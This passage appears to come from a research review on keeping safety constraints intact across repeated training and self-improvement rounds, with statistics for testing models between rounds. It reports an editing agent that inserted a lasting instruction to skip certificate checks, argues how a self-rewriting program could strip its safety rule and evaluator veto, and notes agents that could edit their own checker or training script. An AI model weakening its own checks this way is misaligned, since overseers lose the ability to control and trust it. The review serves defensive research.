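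Rehearsal also worked when the data contained harmful examples. When these made up 30% of the maths dataset, the model trained with DER complied with 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 84.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF failed at this level, with 59.9% compliance. It appears to work well with 10% harmful examples, but those figures need checking, because the reported compliance rates for all three tasks match those for clean data to the first decimal place, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

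DER's main drawback was unnecessary refusals. After maths training with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Storing 50 examples instead of 250 increased compliance with harmful requests only slightly, from 2.3% to 3.5%.

Rehearsal puts the old behaviour back into the loss. With a syntax rule, a developer could go further and keep the original penalty in place by mixing earlier programming prompts into each new round and running the parser on fresh outputs. This would take little extra effort. For hallucination, the developer would also need reference answers that are still correct.

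Alssum and colleagues tested only one round of later training. Gong and colleagues leave open whether protections can survive a longer series of different updates.

### Systems that revise their own instructions

Many recent self-improving systems do not update the model's weights. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a frozen language model and edits its prompts, skills, memory and tool rules between rounds. Before each task, a reviewer model turns the request into a fixed list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent used a valid customer number. After the task, a program tests some of the checks in a copy of the environment, and the reviewer judges the others. GUARD keeps its checks in place but uses them to choose edits instead of adding a penalty to a loss.

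The system ranks each check by its current failure rate plus any recent fall in its pass rate. If an edit lowers a check's pass rate from 100% to 80%, the check gets a priority of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A check that has stayed at 80% gets 0.2, so the system repairs the newly damaged one first.

GUARD accepts an edit only if its gains outweigh its regressions. The paper reports that none of 19 accepted edits caused a regression, and that average performance did not drop at any of 12 changes between blocks of tasks. The theoretical guarantee is narrower, covering only the reviewer's scores on the tasks used to test each edit. Under the acceptance rule, an edit could in principle fix three formatting errors, break one safety rule and still pass. To preserve an invariant, a developer would need to reject any edit that breaks it, whatever the edit's other benefits.

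Pu and colleagues describe an unsafe instruction that persisted after its cause was removed. In a system called Hyperagents, one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. Roesner and Kohno (2026) added tasks with self-signed security certificates to the benchmark that guided the edits. The editing agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. That benchmark apparently did not penalise the insecure code, so nothing pushed the system to remove the instruction.

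Stored experience can weaken a constraint without any attack. Pu and colleagues cite a study of agents that learn from records of earlier tasks. In that study, records of harmless completed tasks made unsafe actions more common. Records of refusals made unsafe actions less common but also led to more unjustified refusals.

Some of these systems have run much longer than Safe RLHF. Hyperagents completed 100 search iterations, and Agent Plasticity followed systems for up to 40 rounds of experience. MASS, which does retrain the model, completed two cycles. Pu and colleagues warn that such figures count different things, and the results mainly concern ability, not whether constraints held.

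### What is known about syntax and hallucination

The closest evidence on syntax and hallucination comes from repeated revision with fixed weights, as in SAHOO, and from experiments with one or two stages of training. Rewarding Llama 3.1 8B only for correct answers eliminated its abstentions on CRAG questions in a single stage. A model trained with TruthRL's error penalty would probably also stop abstaining if a developer dropped the penalty in the next round.

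Restoring the penalty later may not bring back the behaviour. In one test of KARL, the second training stage couldn't recover the abstentions that the first had eliminated, because the model no longer produced any to reward. A developer who drops a penalty for several rounds may therefore need to fine-tune on examples of the lost behaviour before the penalty can work again.

Valid syntax probably survives better when the later task rewards working code, because the tests still catch parse errors, though not banned imports. It may decline if later rounds contain no code. An experiment could test this by training a model with a syntax penalty, then alternating rounds of maths and conversation, and measuring parse errors on the same prompts after every round.

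### How small losses add up

Let $r$ be the share of prompts that the model handles correctly before a round and still handles correctly afterwards. If it starts with every prompt correct, the share after $n$ rounds is $r^n$:

| Kept per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

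For a model to retain 95% of its compliance with the constraints after 20 rounds of training, each round must preserve $0.95^{1/20}$, or 99.74%, of what remained before it. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 1,170 independent prompts without a loss to show with 95% confidence that one round meets this target.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of being lost in every round, independently of earlier rounds, and that lost prompts never recover. Real losses may be uneven. Suppose 10% of prompts are fragile and have a 10% chance of being lost in each round, while the others are never lost. Then 99% still remain after the first round, but 91% remain after 20 rounds instead of 82%, because losses slow as fewer fragile prompts remain.

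Keeping the penalty also lets the model recover constraints it has lost. If each round breaks 1% of the prompts the model handles correctly but repairs half of those it gets wrong, the share correct settles at 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, whereas without repair it would keep falling.

The estimate can also be too optimistic. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, a round of training on maths had a much larger effect than a round on film reviews, so an average over several mild rounds would not predict the damage from the next round.

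### Can a program that rewrites itself keep an invariant?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no safety rule is secure inside a program that can rewrite its own source code. They consider a program that reads its full source $e$, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor $e'$, which then runs in its place:

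$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

The simulator is $f_T$, the evaluator is $V$ and the part that writes changes is $M$. Their argument has four steps:

1. A program of this kind can try every possible text in turn and accept every change. It will eventually store the source code of any other program, and it can then replace itself with that program.
2. A safety rule in the source code is part of the text, so some sequence of changes removes it.
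3. The evaluator could reject such changes, but its own code is also part of the text, so some sequence of changes removes the evaluator's veto.
4. The rule is therefore guaranteed only if something outside the program enforces it, and the program cannot edit that enforcer.

The proof doesn't fully support the theorem behind the first step, which is that every program of this kind can reach every possible source code. Under the paper's definitions, a program's stored rules determine its successor exactly, so each program has only one possible sequence of successors. If $M$ returns the source code unchanged, the program stays the same forever. If $M$ edits only a section of notes, then the safety rule, the evaluator and $M$ itself also survive every round.

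The proof works only if we can choose an $M$ that tries everything and a $V$ that accepts everything. It therefore shows that some programs with this design can delete their safety rules, but not that all of them can. An invariant can be secure inside a program if the program's rules for making changes never affect the invariant or the rules themselves.

*Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a restriction of this kind. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It can replace its utility function, which measures how well it is doing, only if it proves the replacement useful according to the present function. A fake function with huge rewards would fail this test. But the test protects a safety rule only if the present function gives that rule enough weight. The proof also depends on axioms stored in the rewritable code,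 so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang regard the axioms as protected by evaluation rather than by structure.

Nobody can prove in advance how a change to a language model's billions of weights will affect its behaviour, so the advice to enforce rules from outside the model is sensible even though the theorem is too strong.

### When an outside trainer controls the loss

In ordinary fine-tuning, a separate program runs the checker and changes the weights. The model can't edit the penalty, so the argument doesn't apply. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's definition of self-modification excludes changes made by an outside agent. They also find no established evidence that deployed language models can access and control their own weights. An outside checker is the kind of boundary they recommend.

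But an outside checker can keep the penalty intact without preserving the behaviour it trained. The model in Alssum and colleagues' experiments had no control over the loss and still lost most of its refusals after maths training. A developer can also leave the checker's code unchanged but not use it in the next round, or use it on prompts that no longer reveal the violation.

Self-training weakens the boundary between a model and the process that penalizes it. A model that grades its own outputs can't delete the penalty, but each update may change how it grades. A model that writes its own training prompts can leave out the situations in which it breaks the rule, even if it doesn't intend to. An agent that can edit the training script or the checker could remove the penalty without understanding or even reading its own weights.

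### Checks between rounds

A developer can test each new model before using it as the starting point for the next round. The test should use a fixed checker and held-out prompts, and compare the violation rate with a fixed limit. Comparing each model only with its predecessor lets small increases in the rate add up. A tolerance of 0.5 percentage points per round, for example, allows a rise of ten points in 20 rounds. This problem is called "bio-creep" in earlier work on medical software, which Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) cite in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. ReSI avoids it for helpfulness by setting its thresholds relative to the initial model.

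Repeated testing creates another problem. If a test passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time, and 20 such models take independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Wu and colleagues control this by dividing a total error allowance $\delta$ among the tests. One of their schedules gives test $k$ an allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

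The terms cancel when added, so the total never exceeds $\delta$, no matter how many tests follow. Wu and colleagues use this to test whether a change improves a chosen score, but the same schedule can be used to test a limit on violations. For $\delta = 5\%$, the table shows how many independent prompts a model would have to complete without a violation.

| Round | Error allowance | Prompts for a 1% limit | Prompts for a 0.1% limit |
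|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 | 3,688 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 637 | 6,394 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 900 | 9,032 |

The number of prompts grows slowly, but good models can still fail the test. A model with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the stricter limit, would pass in round 20 only 41% of the time. To pass such models more often, the developer needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few violations.

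Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments that didn't involve a language model or a safety rule. They simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to the settings of a numerical program. A quick screening on eight tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. Adding a confirmation test with the error schedule eliminated these mistakes but required about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test in each round also eliminated them, with slightly fewer evaluations than the schedule, so the experiment supports confirming changes but doesn't show that the schedule adds any benefit.

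They also tried the method on the weights of an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its parent on 25,000 sampled images, and the system adopted it. The next candidate, trained from the adopted model, scored 0.4 points higher during development. In the confirmation test, however, it correctly classified 401 images that its parent got wrong but misclassified 405 that its parent got right, so the system kept the parent.

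Such a test is valid only if the developer freezes the candidate before drawing the prompts and keeps those prompts out of training. The candidate must also be unable to change the checker, the test data or the record of earlier tests. Wu and colleagues place all three in a protected layer that the system can't edit.

A frozen checker makes results comparable across training rounds, but it may miss new kinds of violation as the model changes. A developer who trains a better checker can run it and the old one on both the old and new models. If the new checker finds more violations than the old one in both models, it is stricter. If both checkers find more violations in the new model than in the old one, the model has probably got worse. People can then label a sample of the cases where the checkers disagree.

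If a model fails, the developer can return to the last version that passed. For systems like GUARD or Hyperagents, this means restoring the prompts, memory, tool rules and any weights. The unsafe instruction in Hyperagents survived a clean benchmark, so the developer would have to return to a version that predates the instruction, or find and delete it. Repeating the failed round from the restored version would probably cause the same failure unless the developer changed the data or put the missing penalty back.
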